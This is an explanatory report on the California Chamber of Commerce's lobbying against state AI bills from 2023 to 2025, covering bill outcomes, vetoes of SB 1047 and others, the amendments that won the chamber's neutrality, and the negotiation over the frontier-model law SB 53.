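# The California Chamber of Commerce's lobbying record on AI bills, 2023 to 2025

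## How the chamber lobbies and how its record is scored

The California Chamber of Commerce, or CalChamber, is the largest general business lobby in California. It is separate from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in Washington and from Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group. From 2023 to 2025, the state Legislature considered bills on hiring software, chatbots for children, digital copies of performers and the largest general-purpose AI models. The chamber led or joined the business opposition to most of the major bills. Many of those bills failed, but it is harder to establish whether the chamber was the cause, because technology companies lobbied against some of the same bills, the governor had his own views, and a good share of all bills fail every year regardless of who opposes them.

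### Members, directors and staff

According to CalChamber's *Membership Profile* (2025), member businesses account for one-quarter of private sector jobs in the state, and nearly 200 local chambers of commerce are affiliates. About a third of the members have 20 employees or fewer, and 4 percent have 1,000 or more. Because its members vary so much in size, the chamber can present an AI bill as a burden on shops and small employers as well as on software companies, and it regularly does. The profile covers the number of firms but not their dues, so it doesn't show who pays for the lobbying.

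Some large technology companies have belonged to the chamber. Microsoft's *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY21* lists it among the groups to which the company paid between $25,000 and $99,000 that year. Google's vice president of finance, Tom Hutchinson, appears on a CalChamber board list that, judging by the directors' start dates, is from the first half of 2024. As of mid-2026, CalChamber's *Board of Directors Bios* listed no one from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Apple, OpenAI or Anthropic. It did list directors from AT&T, Verizon, Comcast and Sony Interactive Entertainment, along with utilities, banks, insurers, hospitals and hotels.

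CalChamber's *Floor Alert* against SB 1047, the 2024 bill on frontier models (the largest and most capable general-purpose systems), suggests that the chamber's AI membership is wider. It states that "many of our members" had signed the voluntary AI commitments that the White House announced in July 2023. But the chamber issued the alert jointly with other organizations, so "our members" may include companies that belonged only to one of those groups. *The United States*, the Dutch watchdog group SOMO's account of technology lobbying, also counts Big Tech among the employers that the chamber represents. These sources don't establish which AI developers were paying members in a given year.

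Companies without a board seat can still shape the chamber's positions through its policy committees. These committees draft and review policy and make recommendations to the board (CalChamber, 2025). They have eight to 100 members and usually meet two to four times a year. Directors generally chair them and work closely with the policy staff, so the chamber can act quickly on issues that come up between meetings.

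Ronak Daylami was the chamber's most important staff member on AI and signed its main letters. CalChamber (2022) announced her hiring as a privacy specialist in March 2022. She came from the law firm Nielsen Merksamer and had previously worked in the Capitol for nearly ten years, most recently as chief consultant of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That committee hears many of the AI bills she went on to oppose, so she knew how its staff analyze a bill and where they look for compromise. In December 2025, CalChamber (2025) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had named her, by then a vice president, to his new California Innovation Council. The appointment shows that she had standing with the administration, but it cannot explain the governor's decisions on the 2023 to 2025 bills because he had already acted on all of them.

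### From committee to the governor's desk

A bill starts in its author's house, as an Assembly bill (AB) or a Senate bill (SB), and goes first to one or more policy committees. AI bills typically go to the privacy or judiciary committees, and to the labor committees if they concern workers. The chamber's basic lobbying tool at this stage is the position letter. "Oppose" means that the chamber rejects the bill outright. "Oppose unless amended" means that it will fight the bill until the author makes named changes, which gives an author who needs votes a reason to negotiate. "Neutral" means that amendments have led the chamber to withdraw its opposition. Bills can end at this stage without a vote, as happened in April 2025 to two bills that would have charged companies for past greenhouse gas emissions, when their authors canceled the judiciary committee hearings.

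The chamber seldom writes alone. For example, CalChamber's *AB 1776 (Aguiar-Curry) COMPETE Act* (2026), a July 31 letter opposing a bill that is not about AI, carries the logos of hospital, grocery, real estate, insurance, biotechnology and farm groups. It is addressed to the chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee. Legislators who receive such a letter can quickly see which industries in their district object to the bill.

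The words "COST DRIVER" run across the top of that letter. This is the chamber's public label for the bills it most wants stopped; until 2024 the label was "job killer". The chamber also uses the label to bargain, removing it when a bill's author makes concessions. In 2025 it dropped both the label and its opposition to SB 464, a pay data bill, after the author removed a requirement to publish the data. It also dropped the label from AB 325, a bill on pricing algorithms, after amendments, but it still opposed the bill, which the governor signed. The chamber can also give an unlabeled bill high priority. CalChamber (2024) put SB 1047 at the top of its privacy list, which runs in order of priority, without tagging it a job killer, though it did tag a pricing algorithm bill lower on the list.

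Bills that would cost the state money go next to an appropriations committee, which places the expensive ones on its suspense file. Some weeks later the committee announces which it will release and which it will hold, usually without debate and often without giving a reason. A lobby can write to the chair arguing that a bill is too costly, but it is hard to tell how much credit the lobby deserves for the result. On August 15, 2024, the Senate committee held AB 2877, a bill opposed by the chamber that would have restricted the use of children's data to train AI. On the same day the Assembly committee held two AI bills that the chamber supported: SB 893, which would have created a state AI research hub, and SB 933, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

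A bill that passes committee goes to a vote of the full house, then through committees and a floor vote in the other house. If the second house amends the bill, the first must agree to the changes. For floor votes, the lobbying targets all members of the house instead of just committee members, and floor alerts replace letters. A floor alert is a short sheet in capitals and bullet points that tells legislators how to vote. The SB 1047 alert urged a "no" vote and compared the bill to holding an engine maker liable for whatever someone later builds around the engine. One of its links leads to a folder on the chamber's document server, which suggests that chamber staff drafted the sheet for the coalition.

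Lobbyists also work in person at the Capitol. An advocate quoted by SOMO recalled about a hundred people working the floor in the last days of the 2025 session and said half of them were there to kill a single bill on automated decisions. That is one opponent's estimate, and it includes lobbyists for companies and other trade associations as well as the chamber.

Opponents can defeat a bill by persuading legislators to abstain, because an ordinary bill needs 41 ayes in the 80-seat Assembly, however many members vote. In September 2025, AB 596, a bill on the referendum process, failed its final Assembly vote with 37 ayes and 22 noes. Committees work the same way. SB 435, a privacy bill, failed in the Assembly privacy committee in July 2025 with seven ayes and five noes. CalChamber (2025) explains in its yearly vote record that some legislators will not vote against a colleague but will abstain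 to help the chamber, and it credits members who were present and did not vote "aye" on a bill it opposed. A bill's author who lacks the votes may move it to the inactive file, where it waits without a recorded defeat. If this happens in the first year of a two-year session, the bill can return the next January as a two-year bill.

In the last stage, the chamber lobbies the governor and his staff by requesting vetoes. The governor has about a month after the session ends to sign or veto the bills the Legislature has sent him. *Ronak Daylami*, a page in CalChamber's news archive, lists an article on a coalition's request that he veto an election disinformation bill. It also lists an article on a chamber-sponsored bill to teach AI literacy in schools, which Newsom signed in 2024.

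### What the chamber would accept

The chamber does not oppose all AI legislation in principle. In January 2025 it set out its conditions in CalChamber's *Automated Decision-Making Tools* (2025), a chapter of its annual issues guide. The chapter deals with software that makes or shapes decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, but the chamber also offers the conditions as a guide to compromise on other AI bills. Its starting point is that California's civil rights laws already forbid discrimination whether a person or a program makes the decision. From this it concludes that a new law should regulate high-risk uses and leave the technology itself alone. It then lists five minimum requirements:

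- **Narrow scope.** The law should limit the tools, decisions, industries and sizes of business that it covers, and should separate high-risk decisions from low-risk ones.
- **Confidentiality.** Companies' assessments of their own tools should stay out of reach of public records requests, to protect trade secrets and to keep the assessments candid.
- **No side obligations.** A bill on impact assessments should not also give people a right to opt out, to receive detailed notices or to correct data.
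- **One enforcer.** The Attorney General alone should enforce the law, and private parties should have no right to sue.
- **Preemption.** The law should override local rules and also rules by state agencies, two of which were already writing their own.

The chamber and the bills' supporters disagree most about the third condition. The chamber argues that an opt-out does not make a tool less discriminatory and could make it more so, because the tool would learn from less complete data. It gives the example of an emergency room, where a patient who needs lifesaving treatment could hardly be asked to choose. But someone turned down for a loan has an interest in learning why and in having a person review the decision, whether or not the tool is biased on average. The chamber's argument does not address that interest. Under a law that met all five conditions, companies would assess their own high-risk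 tools, keep the results from the public and answer to one state official.

Meeting the chamber's published demands would not guarantee its support. The chamber calls them a minimum and says they would leave other problems unsolved, such as confusion over who counts as a "developer" and who as a "deployer". The demands are still useful for judging amendments because they record what the chamber wanted before the 2025 bills moved. If an amendment removes a right to sue, the bill has moved toward one of these demands, though other groups may have made the same demand.

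### What counts, and as what

The core count includes bills the chamber opposed or sought to amend that deal with AI models, generative AI, chatbots, digital replicas or automated decision systems. Bills on pricing algorithms and workplace monitoring have a separate count because, although they use some of the same vocabulary, they come from antitrust and labor law, where the chamber was fighting long before AI became an issue. Social media and autonomous vehicle bills are in neither count. Each bill in the core count has one of four outcomes.

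| Outcome | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled | The Legislature had not passed the bill by the end of the year, whether it was dead or carried over | AB 1018 (2025), automated decisions |
| Vetoed | Both houses passed the bill and the governor rejected it | SB 7 (2025), automated decisions at work |
| Signed, chamber neutral | The governor signed the bill after the chamber had withdrawn its opposition | SB 942 (2024), detection of AI-generated content |
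| Signed over objection | The governor signed the bill while the chamber still opposed it or wanted changes | SB 243 (2025), companion chatbots |

These categories record results, not causes. A bill signed over the chamber's objection may still have lost the parts the chamber most disliked, so it is not always a complete defeat for the chamber. The same proposal can also be counted more than once. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed impact assessments for automated decisions in AB 331 in 2023, AB 2930 in 2024 and AB 1018 in 2025, so what was largely one dispute counts as three stalled bills.

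### The limits of the chamber's own reports

Most of the positions and outcomes come from the status reports that the chamber publishes each autumn. The reports are generally reliable about what happened to a bill, since anyone can check them against the Legislature's records. But they are selective. CalChamber (2025) lists only what it calls "top priority bills", and its privacy and cybersecurity section leaves out SB 53, the frontier model law that Newsom signed that year, so a scorecard built from that section alone would miss one of the state's best-known AI laws. CalChamber (2023) covers even less, with only one bill that belongs in the core count, AB 331.

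The vote record is even more selective, in a way that makes the chamber look more successful. For 2025 it covers four core AI bills, AB 412, AB 1018, AB 1064 and SB 7, none of which became law that year. The 2025 status report also includes SB 243 and AB 316, a bill on legal defenses in AI liability cases, both of which the governor signed over the chamber's objection. The chamber warns readers that many bills are missing from the vote record. It also has a reason to look effective. CalChamber (2025) advertised to members an "economic impact" of $250 billion from that year's advocacy, and CalChamber's *Policy/Executive Team* (2025) describes its president, Jennifer Barrera, as well known for her success rate with the job killer list.

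The record is also incomplete where the chamber reports that it dropped its opposition "after amendments". These entries show that the amendments came first, but not who asked for them. A bill's author may have made them for a committee chair, a technology company or the governor's office.

Bill numbers and dates can cause smaller errors. The 2024 report uses the number AB 2877 for two different bills, one on AI training data and one on invasive species. For AB 1221, a 2025 workplace monitoring bill, the status report gives May 14, when the bill was on the suspense file, while the vote record gives May 23, when the committee held it. Numbers also start again with each two-year session, so a bill has to be identified by both number and year. AB 316 was an autonomous truck bill in 2023 and the AI liability bill in 2025. AB 412 was first a bill on hospital loans and later one on copyrighted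 material in AI training data, and SB 420 was first about power lines and later about automated decisions.

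## AI bills that stalled in the Legislature or were vetoed

From 2023 to 2025, 15 AI bills that the chamber opposed or sought to change failed to become law. Ten stalled in the Legislature, and Governor Newsom vetoed the other five. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2025 Legislative Bill Summary* (2025) confirms the outcome the chamber reported for each of the 2025 bills except SB 813, which never reached the Assembly.

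| Year | Bill | What it would have done | Chamber's position | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AB 331 | Require bias assessments of automated decision tools and ban discriminatory use | Oppose | Assembly Appropriations suspense file, May |
| 2024 | AB 2930 | Require yearly impact assessments of automated decision tools | Oppose | Senate inactive file, August 31 |
| 2024 | AB 3204 | Make businesses that train AI on personal information register with the state | Oppose | Assembly Appropriations suspense file, May |
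| 2024 | AB 3211 | Require AI developers, large platforms and camera makers to adopt watermarking | Oppose | Senate inactive file, August 31 |
| 2024 | AB 2877 | Restrict the use of children's data to train AI | Oppose | Senate Appropriations suspense file, August 15 |
| 2024 | SB 1047 | Require safety protocols and a shutdown capability for frontier models | Oppose | Vetoed September 29 |
| 2024 | SB 892 | Set standards for the state's purchases of automated decision systems | Oppose | Vetoed September 20 |
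| 2025 | AB 1018 | Regulate automated decision systems in high-stakes uses | Oppose, cost driver | Senate inactive file, September 13 |
| 2025 | AB 412 | Let copyright owners find out whether developers trained generative AI on their works | Oppose | Senate Judiciary Committee |
| 2025 | AB 1405 | Enroll AI auditors with the state and let the public report misconduct | Oppose | Senate Appropriations suspense file, August 29 |
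| 2025 | SB 420 | Require impact assessments of automated decision systems | Oppose | Assembly privacy committee |
| 2025 | SB 813 | Have designated private organizations certify the safety of AI models | Oppose unless amended | Senate Appropriations suspense file, May |
| 2025 | SB 7 | Require notices to workers about automated decision systems and limit employers' use of them | Oppose, cost driver | Vetoed |
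| 2025 | AB 1064 | Keep chatbots capable of certain harms away from minors | Oppose | Vetoed |
| 2025 | SB 11 | Require warnings on tools that make digital replicas | Oppose unless amended | Vetoed |

None of the ten stalled bills died in a recorded floor vote. Five stopped on an appropriations suspense file, three on the Senate's inactive file and two in a policy committee. The suspense file results are the hardest to credit to the chamber, because in 2025 the appropriations committees also held five bills from the AI chapter of the Assembly committee's summary that were not on the chamber's priority list. Those bills dealt with data center energy use (AB 222), chatbot disclosure (AB 410), rent-setting algorithms (SB 52), AI expertise in the Department of Justice (SB 69) and AI in critical infrastructure (SB 833). The chamber may have opposed some of them without listing them as priorities.

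AB 331 is the only AI bill for 2023 in the privacy part of the chamber's report. The closest others are SB 287 and SB 680, which would have penalized social media platforms for designs or algorithms that harm children. Both stalled, but they are not counted here because they are social media bills.

### Three attempts to regulate automated decisions

AB 331 covered software that made, or was a "controlling factor" in, consequential decisions about people in 11 areas of life, from hiring and housing to voting. The bill would have required companies that built or used such tools to assess them for bias every year and send the assessments to the state's Civil Rights Department. Companies using the tools would also have had to notify people subject to these decisions. If a tool alone made the decision, the company would have had to offer another process on request, where technically feasible.

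The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis for the April 11 hearing, *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2023), names four supporters of the bill: the NAACP's California-Hawaii conference, Oakland Privacy, the Israeli-American Civic Action Network and the Santa Monica Democratic Club. Nineteen business trade associations led by the chamber opposed it.

By its April 11 hearing, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's bill already contained some allowances for business. It exempted companies with fewer than 25 employees unless their tool had affected more than 999 people in a year. It also overrode local rules on the same subject and gave companies 45 days to fix a violation before anyone could sue for an injunction. The April 19 version, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 331*, removed most of the private right to sue and left most enforcement to the Attorney General and other public attorneys,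 though individuals could still sue over discrimination itself.

The chamber remained opposed, and in its year-end report it objected to the bill's breadth, to the notices and opt-outs, and to assessments that the department could share with other agencies. These objections match three of the five conditions the chamber published in January 2025: narrow scope, no side obligations and confidentiality. The bill only partly met a fourth condition, preemption, because it overrode local rules but not state agency rules. It never left the Assembly Appropriations Committee and formally died on February 1, 2024.

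AB 2930 went much further, passing the Assembly and reaching the Senate floor. Its terms, as CalChamber described them, were closer to the chamber's conditions. Companies would have sent an assessment to the Civil Rights Department only when the department asked for it, though they would have had just seven days to do so. The chamber's description lists only public enforcers, which suggests the remaining private right to sue had been removed. But the bill still had several enforcers instead of one, and the department could still share assessments with public prosecutors. The maximum penalty had risen from $10,000 to $25,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. The chamber also complained that the bill covered every industry and businesses of all sizes.

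AB 2930 went to the inactive file on August 31, the last day of the two-year session, so it could not return the next January. The concessions had not changed the chamber's position, but they may have helped the bill win the votes it needed to reach the Senate floor.

In 2025 the chamber hardened its opposition by labeling AB 1018 a cost driver; it had not labeled either earlier bill a job killer. It argued that AB 1018 would expose small businesses to liability and hinder useful systems, such as those that speed up credit approvals or detect fraud. The bill's scope appears to have moved away from what the chamber wanted. AB 331 had covered tools that made a decision or were a controlling factor in it. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes AB 1018 as covering systems that "assist or replace" human judgment, which could include systems that assist a decision without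 controlling it.

AB 1018 still carried the chamber's label when it moved to the inactive file on September 13, 2025. The crowd of lobbyists on the floor in the session's last days suggests that opposition extended well beyond the chamber. As a two-year bill, it remained eligible for a Senate vote in 2026.

SB 420, a Senate bill on the same subject, stalled in the Assembly privacy committee in June 2025. The chamber objected that the bill was not limited to high-risk systems. But Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, had her own bill moving from the Assembly to the Senate, so the overlap between the two bills is at least as plausible an explanation as the chamber's lobbying.

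### Watermarks, training data and auditors

AB 3211 would have required AI developers, large online platforms and makers of cameras and recorders to build in technology for identifying AI-generated content. The chamber objected mainly that the technology was not ready. It pointed out that no program could watermark text a few months earlier, and that a mandate might favor the one company closest to a working product. The objection had some merit for text in 2024 but applied less to cameras and platforms. In 2025, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who wrote AB 3211, introduced AB 853, which put duties on those two groups. It became law, so the chamber had helped delay part of the original proposal by a year at most.

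Two bills dealt with the data used to train AI. AB 3204 would have created a public registry of "data digesters", businesses that train AI on personal information. The chamber considered existing privacy law sufficient and feared that a registry would lead to a button for deleting data or opting out, as had happened with the state's registry of data brokers. AB 412 would have required developers to document the copyrighted works used in training. The chamber said the requirements were infeasible, would hurt small AI companies most and would interfere with pending lawsuits. The bill passed the Assembly but was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee at the end of 2025.

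The chamber opposed AB 1405, on AI auditors, as premature. It preferred impact assessments that companies conduct themselves or voluntarily assign to an outside firm. That same year, it opposed two bills that would have required impact assessments, AB 1018 and SB 420. These positions are consistent only if one accepts the chamber's conditions for such a law. The chamber asked for changes to SB 813 instead of rejecting it outright, because it could not tell how the private certifying bodies would work or what criteria they would use.

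### Pricing algorithms

The four bills on pricing software are counted separately. The chamber labeled all four job killers or cost drivers, a much higher share than among the core AI bills.

| Year | Bill | What it would have done | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SB 1154 | Ban pricing algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data | Senate Judiciary Committee |
| 2025 | SB 259 | Limit the data that businesses may use to set online prices | Assembly inactive file, September 12 |
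| 2025 | SB 295 | Ban pricing recommendations to competitors based on competitors' data | Failed on the Assembly floor, September 13 |
| 2025 | SB 384 | Ban price-setting algorithms that process nonpublic data for two or more competitors | Assembly Appropriations suspense file, August 29 |

SB 295 was Senator Melissa Hurtado's second attempt, after SB 1154, and is the only bill in either table that a full house voted down. A fifth pricing bill, AB 446, went to the Senate inactive file on September 10, 2025. Its author had limited it to grocery stores and removed the private right to sue. In response to these changes, the chamber dropped the "cost driver" label but kept opposing the bill.

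### The campaign against SB 1047

SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, was meant to prevent catastrophic harms such as the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction. The spring 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and models with similar performance. It would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a model down completely. It would also have required data centers to collect identifying information from customers who might be training such a model.

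Ten groups in the business coalition, including the technology groups TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee on May 8, 2024. Daylami signed for the coalition. The letter, SIIA's *SB 1047 (Wiener) Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), refers to concerns they had already raised. They argued that AI safety was a federal matter and that developers could not foresee everything others might do with a model. They also objected to fines of up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labor, and 30 percent for repeat violations. Wiener had recently replaced a mandatory safety determination with an optional exemption, but the coalition called this "a distinction without a difference" because the test was the same.

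In August, CalChamber publicized opposition to the bill from outside the business community. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned in *Fortune* that the bill would harm open-source development and university research. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that it focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrable ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a statement against the bill.

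Amendments that summer addressed two complaints from the May letter, about the threat of perjury charges over safety certifications and about a new regulatory division in the Department of Technology. The amended bill replaced the proposed division with a nine-member board, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The coalition dismissed the changes as marginal, and the Legislature passed the bill.

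CalChamber's *SB 1047 (Wiener) Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the coalition's appeal to the governor, is dated September 6 and had 14 signatories. SIIA and the state manufacturers' association were no longer among them, but the National Venture Capital Association and the Los Angeles and San Diego chambers had joined. Near the top, the appeal quoted Newsom's warning, at a Berkeley symposium earlier that year, against overregulating AI and chasing "a shiny object". As an alternative to SB 1047, it proposed an executive order or a new bill the following year, perhaps based on federal safety standards.

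Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. His reasons overlapped with the coalition's on two main points. The coalition had objected that computing power and cost were poor measures of risk, since cheaper and more efficient models could also cause critical harm. Newsom wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" (Michigan Public, 2024). The coalition also wanted the state to regulate uses of AI instead of its development, and Newsom faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data (quoted in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024).

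The Office of Senator Wiener complained that the message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The coalition had made the same pair of criticisms when it called the definition of covered models "overly broad and too narrow". Both can be true of a size threshold, which may cover a harmless large model and miss a dangerous small one. But fixing the second problem would require wider coverage, which the chamber was not seeking.

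The coalition said that the threats were in no way imminent and that the state could wait, but Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The reasons that the press quoted from his veto message also did not include the coalition's complaints about developer liability, customer checks and shutdown requirements. He accepted the chamber's case against this bill's design but not its whole case against state regulation, and the next year he signed a pared-down successor, SB 53.

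In *Legislative Session Wraps*, Barrera (2024) told members that the chamber "helped secure" the veto. This modest claim is probably true, because the chamber organized a broad coalition, asked for the veto and made two arguments that Newsom later used. But he could have found those arguments elsewhere or reached them himself, as his Berkeley remarks suggest. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. The clearest evidence of outside influence points to Li, whom Newsom chose to help lead work on new guardrails. Her own AI company, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024).

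According to Barrera's figures, Newsom vetoed 21 bills that the chamber opposed in 2024 and signed 30, so its opposition was far from decisive once a bill reached his desk.

### Three other vetoes

SB 892 would have required the Department of Technology to write standards for the automated decision systems that the state buys, and every state contract for such a system to comply from 2027. On September 11, 2024, a coalition sent Newsom a letter, published by CCIA as *SB 892 (Padilla) Public Contracts* (2024), asking him to veto the bill. The coalition warned that purchases would stop until the regulations were ready and that the bill's broad definition would cover projects his administration was exploring.

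The governor vetoed SB 892 nine days later. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 892 Veto Message* (2024) cites an inventory of high-risk systems already required by a 2023 law he had signed. His main objections, quoted in the Security Industry Association's *Update on California AI Measures* (2024), were disruption to the state's technology projects, delays and unbudgeted costs. The association had written to him with similar concerns. The chamber also opposed the bill, but the governor had his own reasons to avoid disrupting the purchases because the state was the buyer.

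AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to minors if it could foreseeably encourage self-harm, provide unsupervised therapy or engage in sexual exchanges with them. The chamber's year-end description of the bill is broader and appears to reflect an earlier version. It includes bans on social scoring and on tools that process biometric data. The chamber argued that the bill would affect AI tools for adults as well as children.

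Newsom called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but wrote that its restrictions might amount to a total ban on minors using conversational AI. He wanted young people to learn to use the technology safely, and he promised to work on another bill the next year that would build on SB 243, the chatbot law he had just signed. The outcome was mixed for the chamber, which had also opposed SB 243.

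SB 11 would have required sellers of tools for making digital replicas to warn customers that unlawful use could bring civil or criminal liability. It would also have clarified when a replica violates a person's rights and directed the courts' policymaking body to address AI-generated evidence. The chamber wanted amendments because it considered penalties of up to $25,000 a day excessive for a missing warning. According to *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), Newsom vetoed the bill, saying he doubted that a warning would be enough to deter people from impersonating others.

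## AI bills signed after amendments or over the chamber's objection

Governor Newsom signed 11 of the AI bills in the core count, all in 2024 and 2025. The chamber had gone neutral on two, opposed or wanted changes to seven, and offered to support the other two if their authors amended them. The table also includes AB 325, a pricing algorithm law from the separate count.

| Chamber's last recorded position | Year | Bill | What it does |
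|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2024 | SB 942 | Requires AI companies to offer a tool for detecting content made with their systems, and to mark that content |
| Neutral | 2024 | AB 2013 | Requires developers to publish summaries of the data used to train generative AI |
| Oppose | 2024 | AB 1008 | Specifies the formats in which personal information can exist, including in AI systems |
| Oppose | 2024 | AB 1836 | Creates liability for digital replicas of dead performers made without consent |
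| Oppose | 2024 | AB 2602 | Limits the use of digital replicas in place of a person's performance |
| Oppose | 2024 | AB 2655 | Requires large platforms to block or label deceptive election content |
| Oppose unless amended | 2025 | SB 53 | Requires developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| Oppose | 2025 | SB 243 | Regulates companion chatbots |
| Oppose unless amended | 2025 | AB 316 | Limits the defenses available when AI causes harm |
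| Oppose | 2025 | AB 325 (separate count) | Restricts pricing algorithms that draw on competitors' data |
| Support if amended | 2024 | AB 2355 | Regulates AI-altered images in political campaigns |
| Support if amended | 2024 | AB 2839 | Lets candidates and voters sue over certain AI-made campaign material |

### Bargaining over detection tools and training data

SB 942, by Senator Josh Becker, is the clearest case of a bill that legislators amended until the chamber dropped its opposition. According to CalChamber (2024), the original version would have required AI developers to give the public a standalone tool for detecting AI content, on the web and in a mobile app, and to let users put visible and hidden watermarks into everything their systems produced. The chamber considered these standards technically impossible to meet.

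The final law keeps the detection tool but lets a company limit access to it in response to demonstrable security risks. Companies must embed hidden marks only where this is technically feasible and reasonable. A company has 96 hours, up from 72, to revoke a license after learning that the licensee has modified its system in violation of the law. The law takes effect later than Becker first proposed.

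The feasibility condition matters most because it makes a fixed duty depend on the state of the technology. It also addresses the complaint that kept the chamber opposed to AB 3211, the other watermarking bill of 2024. Any AI developer would have had the same reasons to want these changes, so they are better evidence of what secured the chamber's neutrality than of who proposed them.

The chamber went neutral on AB 2013 after an amendment reduced the bill to "high-level summaries" of training datasets and limited it to systems the public uses. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) gives January 1, 2026 as the deadline for developers to post this information on their websites.

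A high-level summary may not tell a novelist whether a developer trained on her book. AB 412, the copyright bill that stalled in 2025, would have let her find out. The chamber argued, among other things, that the bill would undermine "recently passed legislation", which probably means AB 2013. If so, the chamber used the 2024 compromise as a reason not to go further a year later.

### Digital replicas, personal data and election deepfakes

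Two other bills became law in 2024 despite the chamber's opposition. AB 1836 makes anyone who produces or distributes an unauthorized replica of a dead performer liable for $10,000 or the actual damages, whichever is greater. The chamber still opposed it after amendments added exceptions for uses such as news, sports broadcasts, scholarship and satire. AB 2602 protects people whose replicas could replace their own work.

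The chamber argued that AB 1008 misdescribed how language models store data and that California's privacy law already covered personal information in every format. If the chamber was right about the existing law, AB 1008 changed little in practice and was only a minor defeat for the chamber.

The chamber made a more substantial case against AB 2655, arguing that platforms cannot know for certain whether someone has manipulated a video, so they would remove lawful political speech to avoid being sued. It was friendlier to AB 2355 and AB 2839, and in its summaries of those bills it emphasized how many people could sue. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down AB 2655 and AB 2839. The judge ruled that AB 2655 conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, and struck down AB 2839 on free speech grounds.

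### SB 53, the frontier model law

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier models. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their final report, in June 2025, favored public disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and outside evaluation.

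Senator Wiener's new bill, SB 53, had already passed the Senate 37 to 0 in May, according to the vote record in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). At that point it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On July 8 Wiener added disclosure rules based on the experts' report, and the chamber's serious objections began then. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* calls the enacted bill the first state law to regulate frontier developers directly.

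The law covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 11 hearing, sets out their duties:

- **Safety plans.** Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
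- **Reports on new models.** The same large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. Smaller frontier developers publish only basic facts, such as its intended uses.
- **Incident reports.** All frontier developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours.
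- **Whistleblowers.** Developers may not silence or punish employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a violation of the law.

Under the bill, each large developer chooses its own safety precautions, rather than following a state standard, and faces a penalty if it ignores them. Senator Wiener's office said the bill would write into law the voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. Anthropic supported it, arguing that without such a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programs.

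The chamber, CCIA and TechNet jointly opposed the bill unless it was amended, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Chamber of Progress and the Business Software Alliance opposed it outright. The chamber's coalition had softened its tone since 2024, when it dismissed Wiener's amendments to SB 1047 as marginal. This time it thanked him for "meaningful improvements" and asked for further changes.

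### What the coalition asked for and what changed

SB 53 is the best test of the chamber's influence through amendment because the coalition made its requests in writing before the bill changed. An earlier analysis also titled *SB 53* (2025), which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a July 16 hearing, quotes the coalition's letter at length.

| Issue | Coalition's request in July | Text in September |
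|---|---|---|
| Power to redefine who is covered | No unchecked power for the Attorney General | The Department of Technology advises the Legislature |
| Definitions of risk | Merge overlapping terms; exclude publicly available information and harm to which a model did not materially contribute | Merged, with both exclusions |
| Published safety plans | Less detail, to protect security | No longer "in specific detail" |
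| Reports on new models | Accept the model cards that developers already publish | Accepted |
| False statements | Penalize only intentional or reckless ones | Exempts reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Incident reports | More flexibility than 15 days | 15 days, but developers may amend a report later |
| Who is covered | Decide by the model's risk, not the developer's size | Still decided by computing power and revenue |
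| Models that others modify | No duties for the original developer | No clear exemption |
| Time to fix violations | At least 60 days | None |

The two exclusions from the definition of catastrophic risk are close to the wording of the letter, which the chamber wrote jointly with technology groups. The committee wrote that the bill had narrowed "to address opposition concerns", so the overlap is not a coincidence. But the chamber's influence on the changes can't be separated from that of the technology groups.

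The change for contractors went further than the coalition had asked. The coalition objected in its letter to calling contractors "employees", because the term might affect their legal status elsewhere, and suggested protecting employees and contractors as "covered persons". The September text removed contractors from the protections, so an outside tester who finds a dangerous flaw in a model has no protection under this law.

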